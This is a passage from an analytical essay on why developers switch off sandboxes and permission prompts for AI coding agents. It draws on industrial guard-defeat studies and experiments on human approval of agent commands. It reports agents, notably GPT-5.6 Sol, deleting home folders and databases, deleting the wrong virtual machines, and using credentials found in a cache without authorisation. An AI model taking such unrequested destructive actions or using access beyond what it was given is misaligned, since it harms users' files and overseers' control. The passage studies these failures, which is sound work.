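An automated reviewer that combined the findings of Codex and Gemini rated the change a high-severity regression, because an agent that was supposed only to read code could now edit the user's files. It suggested running the review in a temporary copy of the project. It also flagged the release-notes script, which now ran with full access though it only had to read a prompt and write one file. wesm merged the change within nine minutes of uploading the final version. The reason given in the accompanying note, which lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, was that roborev runs in trusted environments on the operator's own code and so didn't need a sandbox. wesm also added this reasoning to the project's review guidelines so that security reviewers would stop flagging the issue.

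If this counts as a violation, it is among the clearest necessary ones on the public record, because the safeguard had stopped the tool from doing its job and no milder setting worked. But the justification that the code was trusted does not address the reviewer's concern that the agent might make a mistake. Trusted code only makes an attack through the code less likely.

The claim that this was the "only working option" was also true only of the settings Codex offered. By 7 April, wesm had written a different fix, in which roborev reads the change itself and puts the text into the prompt, so Codex no longer has to open the files. A separate setting turns the sandbox off on systems where bwrap fails entirely. The better solution had been possible all along but took more engineering, and in the meantime reviews weren't working. Anyone who used the 2 April version got reviews without a sandbox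 by default, whether or not they had read the pull request.

### Output and adoption targets

Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* (2026). This is weak evidence of pressure to bypass safeguards, since the target doesn't reward speed and a developer can meet it with every confirmation prompt switched on. The target may bring in people who would not otherwise have chosen an agent, and it makes an awkward tool harder to abandon.

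A target for output makes switching safeguards off attractive. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company met its target, as monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

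Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approvals without comments roughly doubled.

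If these figures share a baseline, the number of pull requests with a substantive human review rose by about two thirds, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. People were reviewing more than before but still falling behind, which looks more like overload than laziness. Skipping human review was also partly the company's decision, since it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

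He and colleagues measured code review, so their figures are not rates of permission bypass. Answering permission prompts also requires a person to check an agent's work, so similar pressure could plausibly affect it. But it is hard to say how much of the change in review came from the target. Output barely moved when the officer announced the target and rose mainly as each developer started using AI and then used it more, so the extra code might have overwhelmed reviewers even without the target.

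Losing that review also did no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, although this measure misses many defects and outages. A manager who saw twice the output and no rise in the reversal rate would have little reason to slow anyone down.

### Colleagues and vendors

Other people's habits affect what seems normal. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the sizable minority there who allowed every `python` command copied the rule from one another or each reached it alone. Norms can also favour caution, as at Nuro. Chad Kunsman, of the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most work but approves each action by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, and added that "you're still responsible for what happens". His approach is close to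 the formula, since he reads more where L is large.

Vendors make money from agents that work without supervision, and they advertise this ability. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Wiesen calls approving nearly every command "inefficient and pesky" and says a major benefit of Codex is escaping tedious work. A customer who bought an agent because of such advertising will probably see frequent approval prompts as a defect.

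These articles from both companies do promote an automatic reviewer or a sandbox as safer than bypass mode, and names like `danger-full-access` and `--dangerously-skip-permissions` make the risk hard to miss. The stronger complaint is about the period before those alternatives existed, when the companies were already selling long autonomous runs and users had to choose between constant approval prompts and none.

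### What defeated machine guards show

Factories have dealt with this problem for decades. A guard keeps a worker's hands away from moving parts, and many guards have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the guard is open. Workers bypass interlocks by bridging the switch or inserting a spare key.

The HVBG, the federation of German industrial accident insurers that later became part of the DGUV, published the largest early study, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, in 2006. The researchers collected 940 short questionnaires on metalworking firms, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists, and asked what share of guards workers had defeated. The average answer was about 37%, which Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, break down into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These are experts'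 estimates, and the specialists employed by the companies gave a lower one, just under a third.

Inspectors also filled in a detailed questionnaire on 202 defeated guards they came across during visits, usually with the help of the machine's operator. The answers have a lot in common with the agent cases:

- For 30 to 40% of the machines on which someone had defeated a guard for automatic running or setting up, no safe way of doing the task existed with the guard working.
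- Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool.
- Nearly 60% of respondents said the company tolerated it, and 14% said the company expected it. One operator in ten reported strong pressure from colleagues.
- In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown how to do it, and in 10 the machine came with the means.
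- On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the danger at 4.23 and operators at 2.53.

Inspectors studied only guards that someone had already defeated, so the 202 cases can't show how often workers put up with an equally awkward guard. Operators talking to an inspector also had a motive to blame the machine.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated it, and on 22.9% where managers did not. About 45% said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stay out of the way until someone reaches into danger. The survey recruited volunteers through trade fairs and social media,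 and companies that tolerate defeated guards may differ in other ways. Still, the gap between types of device is hard to explain by workers' character, since reckless workers would presumably defeat both.

Like a light barrier, a sandbox does nothing noticeable until a command crosses its boundary. But roborev's developer found that a faulty sandbox can obstruct work as badly as a steel door.

Standards writers have since treated the incentive to defeat safeguards as a design problem. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the international interlock standard ISO 14119, has a clause headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". NHP Electrical's *Safety Systems Must Be Designed For Productivity* (2014) describes the method in an Australian standard. The designer lists the machine's modes, such as normal running, cleaning and maintenance, and the tasks people do in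 each, then checks whether the safety system allows every task and must redesign the system if it doesn't. In the version in Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, the designer also rates what a worker would gain without the protective device as none, minor or substantial, and tries to remove the gain through design or a new operating mode.

A designer could assess Codex in the same way. The ratings here are rough judgements based on the cases above.

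| Task | Possible with the safeguard on? | Gain from bypassing |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files inside the project folder | Yes, without a prompt | None |
| Reading files on Windows, September 2025 | Yes, but nearly every command needed approval | Substantial |
| Working overnight with manual approval | Only until the first request | Substantial |
| Reviewing a large change in roborev, April 2026 | No, where bwrap had the fault | Substantial |

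It is harder to show that this approach has led people in factories to defeat safeguards less often. In the DGUV's later survey, 57% of respondents thought the practice had declined over ten years. Yet respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27% of machines overall and on almost 40% in wood and metalworking. The 2006 study counted guards and the later one counted machines, so the figures can't be compared to show a trend. They do suggest that the problem persisted despite more than a decade of standards and campaigns.

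### Barcode scans and browser warnings

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine to confirm that the right patient is getting the right drug. In 2008, Ross Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to a computer cart. Others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them on one cart. The work was a qualitative catalogue, so it doesn't show which workarounds were common.

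*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, points to similar causes, including missing or unusable barcodes, interruptions, inflexible software, and procedures that don't fit the way nurses work. A nurse who can't scan a torn wristband still has to give the patient the medicine, much as a programmer with a broken sandbox still has work to finish.

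These workarounds are harder to detect than a defeated guard. A nurse who scans a barcode stuck to a cart produces a record of a completed check, even though nobody has checked the patient. A user who approves a prompt without reading it leaves the same kind of false record.

Browser warnings provide the best numbers, because researchers could record what people did. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied 25.4 million warnings shown to consenting Chrome and Firefox users in May and June 2013. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing sites. They clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity, and 70.2% of Chrome's.

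Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning and Chrome required one. Firefox also remembered a user's decision by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit, so part of the gap may come from Chrome users repeatedly dismissing warnings about sites they already trusted. The two browsers may also have attracted different people. Google's redesign of the Chrome warning was a cleaner test, and the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

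A warning's accuracy probably matters as well as its design. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas badly configured but harmless sites triggered many SSL warnings, so p in the formula was high for malware warnings and low for SSL warnings. Users heeded the malware warnings more. Permission prompts are closer to the SSL case, since OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it handled.

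Akhawe and Felt also found evidence that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often, though they inferred skill partly from whether people used test versions of the browser. Expertise may make people better at judging a warning and more confident about dismissing it. Training programmers to understand the risks of agents therefore wouldn't necessarily make them keep the prompts on.

### When nothing goes wrong

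The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for how a group comes to accept departures from a rule as normal. Her best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each time a departure does no harm, people become more confident that it is safe, and the next one needs less justification. Rasmussen's pressures push people towards the boundary of safe work, and normalization of deviance helps explain why they stop noticing that they have moved.

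Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* on his blog Embrace The Red. He argues that companies are gradually coming to rely on language model output, especially in agents, even though the models are unreliable and system designers shouldn't trust them. Willison, writing about the essay in December 2025, worried that nobody would care about prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads) until it caused a spectacular loss. Both offered an analogy and a warning, but did not measure how attitudes at any company had changed.

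At the invented rate of one dangerous command in 5,000, a user who lets an agent run 1,000 commands unchecked has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Most of these users would conclude from experience that bypass mode is safe. The German researchers saw the same reasoning among machine operators, for whom "nothing has happened a thousand times" turned into "nothing ever happens".

In July 2026, after users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, a developer who blogs as AkitaOnRails published *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* The post describes five months of almost daily work with agents, the last two entirely in bypass mode, without one unwanted deletion. The blogger's first hypothesis about other people's losses is that they wrote vague prompts. But if the agents had run 10,000 commands in that time, a clean record would rule out,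 with 95% confidence, only deletion rates above about 3 in 10,000. A rate of 1 in 5,000 would still be consistent with it. Models also change every few months, so a good record with one is limited evidence about the next.

### Carelessness and bravado

Some people do remove safeguards for poor reasons. In the 2006 study by the DGUV's predecessor, 3% of operators saw defeating a guard as a sporting challenge, and 29% agreed that they were brave and accepted the higher risk of an accident. Nearly a third regarded the guard as harassment and said the machine didn't need one. Convenience was among the reasons respondents gave most often. The researchers played down the 29% because most operators saw little danger that would call for bravery. That reading is reasonable, but others are possible.

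The finding that fits a purely sympathetic account least well is that in 69% of cases where someone had defeated a guard for a particular task, it stayed defeated when the machine went back to automatic running. Respondents said that 90% of the defeated guards would have been quick to restore. An obstructive guard explains why someone would defeat it, but not why they would leave it off afterwards, which is better explained by forgetfulness, habit or indifference. A user who turns on full access for an AI agent to get round one error and leaves it on for months is doing the same thing.

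Manufacturing Automation, a trade magazine, published the opposite argument, that a rational worker would never defeat a device without something to gain. This is true if a gain can be anything the worker values, including amusement, but then the argument doesn't rule out any reason for defeating a device. The formula has the same weakness, because any choice can look sensible after the fact if we assume a low enough p or L. Using it therefore requires evidence about what the person could lose and what they knew.

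A log that recorded only the permission mode would not show whether the user had considered the risks. The blogger AkitaOnRails runs agents in a sandbox when a session looks risky, takes frequent snapshots of the disk, makes daily backups to a separate device, and holds that no agent should ever have access to production. The blogger expects to recover a deleted folder in about two minutes, a loss of $3.33 at $100 an hour. By the formula, reading prompts to prevent deletions would therefore be a waste of time, though backups would not help with a leaked password. Another user in the same mode, with no backup and a live database within the agent's reach, might not have given the risks any thought.

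Investigators could distinguish users responding to friction from careless ones by checking whether their caution varies with the stakes, as Kunsman's does. Someone responding to friction should bypass prompts mostly in containers and disposable projects, while a careless user would do it everywhere. Timing could also help, since switching to full access straight after ten prompts or a sandbox error suggests frustration, while doing so in the first minute of the first session suggests habit or bravado. Investigators could also check whether the user turned the safeguard back on once the obstacle had gone.

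Agent makers already have much of this information in their logs, and hospital researchers have shown how to collect it where no log exists. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, disguised observers in four Dutch hospitals recorded nurses' workarounds and possible risk factors, and the researchers used a statistical model to look for associations between them. This method doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own motives after something has gone wrong.

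The arrival of automatic reviewers also helps test whether people switch safeguards off mainly to avoid interruptions. By April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (units of text the model processes) in OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, according to Trębacz and colleagues. That fits the view that many people will accept a safeguard that rarely interrupts them, although token counts give more weight to heavy users and an employer can influence which settings its staff use. Claude Code's change of default in August allows a stricter test with ordinary customers. Users who had bypassed prompts mainly to avoid interruptions lost most of their reason to do so. If many of them went back to bypass mode on machines with no container and no backup, avoiding interruptions would be a poor explanation for their choice.

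## How much protection a permission prompt gives when it is left on

People who blame a user for switching off a safeguard assume that it would have prevented the loss. A permission prompt prevents a loss only if the user reads the dangerous command, recognises the danger and refuses. Several groups have measured how often people stop dangerous commands this way, and their results range from about one in seven to nearly nine in ten.

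### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

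Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements in each direction, 800 and 6, and the other two cells follow from these:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the reviewer's blocks would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were a poor backup when it wrongly allowed a command.

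Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a difference between the groups, since people who click quickly get through more prompts and may be more common in the later group. Fatigue during the session also accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had performed at the early rate, the group would still have missed 83% of the commands, compared with the actual 86.4%.

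Anthropic published the experiment to justify a product change. The testers had no files or customers of their own at stake, so by the formula in the previous section, they had almost nothing to gain from reading the prompts. People working on their own code would probably do better, though it's unclear by how much. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also doesn't break the result down by type of command, so the average could hide a large difference between deleting a home folder and uploading a file to an unfamiliar address.

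Anthropic doesn't treat 13.6% as the limit of what a person can do. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier engineering article, it conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### Approval rates and real sessions

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the August announcement; the engineering article gave 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but careful users would also approve most prompts. If one command in 5,000 were dangerous, a hypothetical rate, a user who judged every prompt correctly and refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.98% of them. Real users refuse 3%, which is 150 times as many, presumably because they also refuse commands that are merely unhelpful.

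The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a plan is easier to judge than a shell command because it is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants built. Users may also reject a plan to ask for changes. The gap between 39% and the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts is consistent with people paying less attention to the prompts, but it doesn't show how many approved prompts should have been refused.

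Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions in auto mode. It started with sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more (7 is the level of deleting rows from a production database), 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

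Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved people's own work. However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode. Anthropic would have found the same percentages if, for example, 24 of 1,000 flagged automatic sessions and 24 of 381 flagged manual sessions had contained serious harm.

Users also chose their own mode. If many of them save manual approval for production infrastructure, as Chad Kunsman at Gusto does, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if manual approval works well. The comparison also left out sessions in bypass mode, so it can't show how much harm prompts prevent compared with having no prompts.

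### What independent studies found

People did far better in a browser game in which they approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the agent's task to read sensitive files, such as stored cloud credentials.

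The command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It looks routine, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and in the game the script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents.

Players were vigilant, but they also refused many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which only clears a folder of build output, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. A programmer who refused nearly half of all routine deletions would get little use from an agent, so few people could stay this suspicious at work.

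*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better permission prompts help. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation. In one, an agent asked to send an approved auditor a spreadsheet that it had earlier filled with data the user had said not to share.

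Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. Reorganising the same information around the consequence of the action lowered the rate to 24.2%. Only 20 people used each interface, so the last improvement could be due to chance, but the overall drop suggests that many approvals came from missing information as well as inattention.

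The fuller prompts also took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the best one. At 33 seconds per decision, a person would need about six and a half hours to answer the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people outside the software industry, who are closer to Tassos M than professional testers are. Thirty-four of them approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant, blocking 59.6% of those that went beyond its task. Some of these actions were fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. But 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, though the task didn't call for it.

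Another 44 participants had an automatic reviewer that handled 8 of the 18 actions and left them 10 to decide, including all 7 that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far. Having fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably better at blocking those actions, although 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue.

| Study | Share of requests that were unsafe or beyond the task | Share of these that people refused |
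|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev, all threats | About 34% | About 66% |
| scalex.dev, obviously destructive commands | About 34% of all commands were threats | 88.3% |

Danger was common in every study except Anthropic's, which makes Anthropic's the most realistic in this respect. The game's players also knew they were there to spot threats. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that people who don't expect a threat notice much less. In that study, 303 participants did realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a general warning at the start noticed anything odd. An alert that interrupted their work raised this to 25.0%. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the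 rest. These percentages don't belong in the table because they measure whether people noticed deception, not whether they approved commands.

None of these experiments observed developers approving commands on their own projects. Surveys can ask developers about that work, but they rely on self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. One interviewee, who questions any deletion request, recalled an agent asking to delete the C: drive. If developers do slow down for such requests, 13.6% is too low for the commands that matter most here.

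Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who review code carefully were almost as likely to do this as the others (61% against 67%). Those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do it than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning users about past incidents may therefore do little to make them read prompts.

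*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used months of code review records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would make approving more of their work reasonable. Reviewing a finished change also differs from answering a prompt in the middle of a task.

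### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists had shown long before coding agents existed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. When they cut the share of images that contained one from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Dangerous commands would be rarer still, at one in 5,000, or 0.02%.

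Wolfe's result is equivalent to multiplying the odds of a miss by about 5.7. If the same factor applied to scalex.dev's players, they would catch about a quarter of all threats instead of two thirds, and 57% of obviously destructive commands instead of 88%. These are rough guesses because reading a command is a different task from searching an image, but they suggest that rarity alone could explain much of the gap between the game and Anthropic's experiment.

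People miss rare targets partly because they get used to answering "no target" and start to answer too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last response. A user who approves a deletion usually has no such chance, because the agent runs the command immediately.

Experience offers limited protection. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss targets more often when they are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of attempted remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and adding a second searcher. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased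 false alarms.

Research on vigilance suggests the same, since people get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that those experiments mostly used signals that appeared only briefly. A permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. A user who misses the danger had time to read the command, so the explanation has to include why they didn't use that time.

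Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little and so missing its failures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People often use an agent so that they can do something else meanwhile. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is also more likely when the system is highly reliable, and it affects experts as well as novices. Therefore, as agents make fewer dangerous mistakes, users will probably become worse at catching those that remain.

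### What would have happened with the safeguard on

Suppose 100 users in bypass mode each lose files to one dangerous command. If prompts had been on, about 14 of them would have refused the command, based on the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The other 86 would have approved it and lost their files anyway. If all 100 had already answered 50 prompts, about five would have refused it.

For a command that plainly deletes a home folder or a whole drive, 14 is probably too low. The game's rate would give 88, and the rough adjustment for rarity would give 57. At either of those figures, the prompt would have prevented the deletion for most users who could read the command. It would have helped someone like Tassos less, because he was not a developer and expected the agent to clear a cache.

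The calculation also assumes that the agent runs the same commands whether prompts are on or off. Some accidents require several dangerous steps, and the user can stop the agent at each prompt. If the chance of stopping it is 13.6% at each of five prompts, and the chances are independent, the user would stop the sequence about 52% of the time. Prompts also keep an agent from working unattended overnight, so it proposes fewer dangerous commands. Turning prompts off can therefore add risk even for someone who never read them.

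A sandbox that forbids writing outside the project folder would have stopped nearly all 100 deletions of a home folder, because the operating system blocks the command whether or not anyone is paying attention. It fails if the user has made the home folder itself the project, if an allow-rule lets the command run outside the sandbox, or if the agent asks to leave the sandbox and the user agrees. If agents asked to leave in 20 of the 100 cases and users refused at Anthropic's rate, about 17 deletions would go ahead.

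However, the sandbox does not protect ordinary files inside the project, and it protects a remote database only if it also blocks the connection. The table gives rough numbers for 100 dangerous commands of each kind, with only the named safeguard in place.

| Safeguard | Deleting the home folder | Deleting ordinary project files | Deleting a live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts, at Anthropic's rate | 14 stopped, probably more | 14 stopped | 14 stopped |
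| Sandbox limited to the project folder | Nearly all stopped | None stopped | None stopped, unless it blocks the network |
| Read-only database role | None stopped | None stopped | Nearly all stopped |

An automatic reviewer would stop about 89 of each kind at the experiment's rate. However, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found that Anthropic's reviewer misses far more on deliberately ambiguous tasks than the company had reported. Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he was more interested in running agents without access to anything they could damage.

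The user's decision to turn off a safeguard therefore explains some accidents much better than others. A Claude Code user who enters bypass mode with the sandbox still on gives up a check that, on the best available figure, would have caught about one dangerous command in seven. A Codex user who chooses full access also gives up the sandbox, and if the agent then deletes the home folder, the deletion very probably would not have happened without that choice. If the agent instead deletes a live database using administrative credentials, the decision to give it those credentials matters more than either setting.

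## Four incidents and the explanations given for them

Between late 2025 and July 2026, four accidents with coding agents started public arguments about who was at fault. OpenAI traced a group of file deletions to a model error in a mode that users had turned on. Amazon attributed an outage to an employee's excessive permissions. An engineer who lost a live database blamed himself, and a photographer whose drive Google's Antigravity wiped accepted part of the blame and assigned the rest to Google. The cases differed in which safeguard was missing and who could have restored it.

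### Codex and the deleted home folders

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in early July 2026. On or about 10 July, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted that the flagship model, Sol, had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to AkitaOnRails, a subagent (a second agent handling part of a job) got the value of `$HOME` wrong during a review and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, a command that deletes Shumer's home folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. He stopped it partway through, but most of the files were already gone.

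The next day, a user called goodalexander got the same behaviour on a test network. This time the agent ran `rsync`, a copying program that can also delete files, on the root of the filesystem and deleted system folders. The losses were similar in kind, but goodalexander had chosen to run the agent on a disposable machine.

Three days after Shumer's post, according to an article listed in the AI Incident Database, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his entire production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that the model had run "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often fill and empty a database. Lemos was using full access, according to *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, and said that no other model had ever done this to him. A third developer,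 Joey Kudish, also lost files but had backups.

On 16 July, Willison reposted an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who named full access mode as the most common setting. According to Sottiaux, the model tried to change `$HOME`, the environment variable that tells programs where a user's personal files are, so that it pointed to a temporary folder. The model then deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake. Unless the change has taken effect, a command to delete `$HOME` deletes the user's documents instead of temporary files.

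Someone reading a permission prompt could easily miss that difference, because the command may look the same in both cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes this point about file operations in general. Even a routine instruction to build a project may run a script that damages something several steps later. In Shumer's case the command contained the full path, so a careful reader would have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

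Sottiaux did not blame only the users. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes his statement more fully, including the line "This is of course not how we want the system to behave". He said this applied even when users had turned on full access without the sandbox or Auto-review. He was more generous to users than many commentators were, and he accepted that a risky mode must still meet a standard.

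His phrase "honest mistake" was less apt, because applying it to a model makes a product defect sound like a blameless human error. Safety researchers use such language for people, to distinguish errors made in good faith from recklessness. Willison called the defect a bug, and several Slashdot readers objected to the phrase. One asked sarcastically whether the industry had moved past "bugs" and "defects".

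The explanation also fits Shumer's loss much better than Lemos's. Deleting `$HOME` removes files from a personal computer, whereas Lemos lost a database after the model ran tests against it. Sottiaux's account of the temporary folder doesn't explain why the model ran destructive tests on live data. Full access may have mattered in Lemos's case too, since Codex's usual defaults require approval for network use, but the agent also needed the credentials it had been given to reach the database.

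The explanation became more categorical as other people retold it. Sottiaux said the deletions "most commonly" occurred in full access mode. In Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, this became "almost always", and Vaughan wrote that not one reported deletion had occurred behind the sandbox or approval prompts. Vaughan may be right about that week's reports, since a working sandbox should prevent the deletion of a home folder outside the project. Vaughan also wrote in the subtitle that the deletions prove the sandbox "was never optional", although the product let users turn it off.

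Sottiaux also said that such deletions happen "extremely rarely". Slashdot readers doubted this, since many people who lose files never post about it. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish the number of deletions and the number of GPT-5.6 sessions in full access mode.

### What OpenAI knew about the model

OpenAI had publicly described this tendency before Shumer posted. In its safety report on the models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that in tests of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not requested. OpenAI added that the absolute rates remained low.

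*大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the deletions, gives more detail. OpenAI attributed the behaviour partly to over-eagerness to finish a task and partly to the model reading instructions loosely, treating an action as permitted unless the user had clearly prohibited it. In one example, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers in the cloud) named 1, 2 and 3. Sol did not find them where it looked, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead, which ended active processes and removed working files. Its output acknowledged only afterwards that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. In another example, Sol could not read some cloud files, so it searched the computer for login credentials, found some in a hidden cache and used them without the user's authorisation.

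The virtual machines resemble Lemos's database more than Shumer's home folder because they were remote, so limiting which local files the agent could change would not have protected them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI had also found that standing instructions to be especially persistent made the problem worse. A user who wants an agent to work through the night might well write such an instruction without connecting it to the risk of deletion.

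According to the system card, OpenAI also changed its own precautions. It had evaluated and released earlier models with extra instructions that urged caution, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, with the aim of "improving autonomy without relying on extra cautious prompting". OpenAI tests whether a model can complete a task without overwriting changes that testers have planted in its working environment. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a combined measure that also required completing the task.

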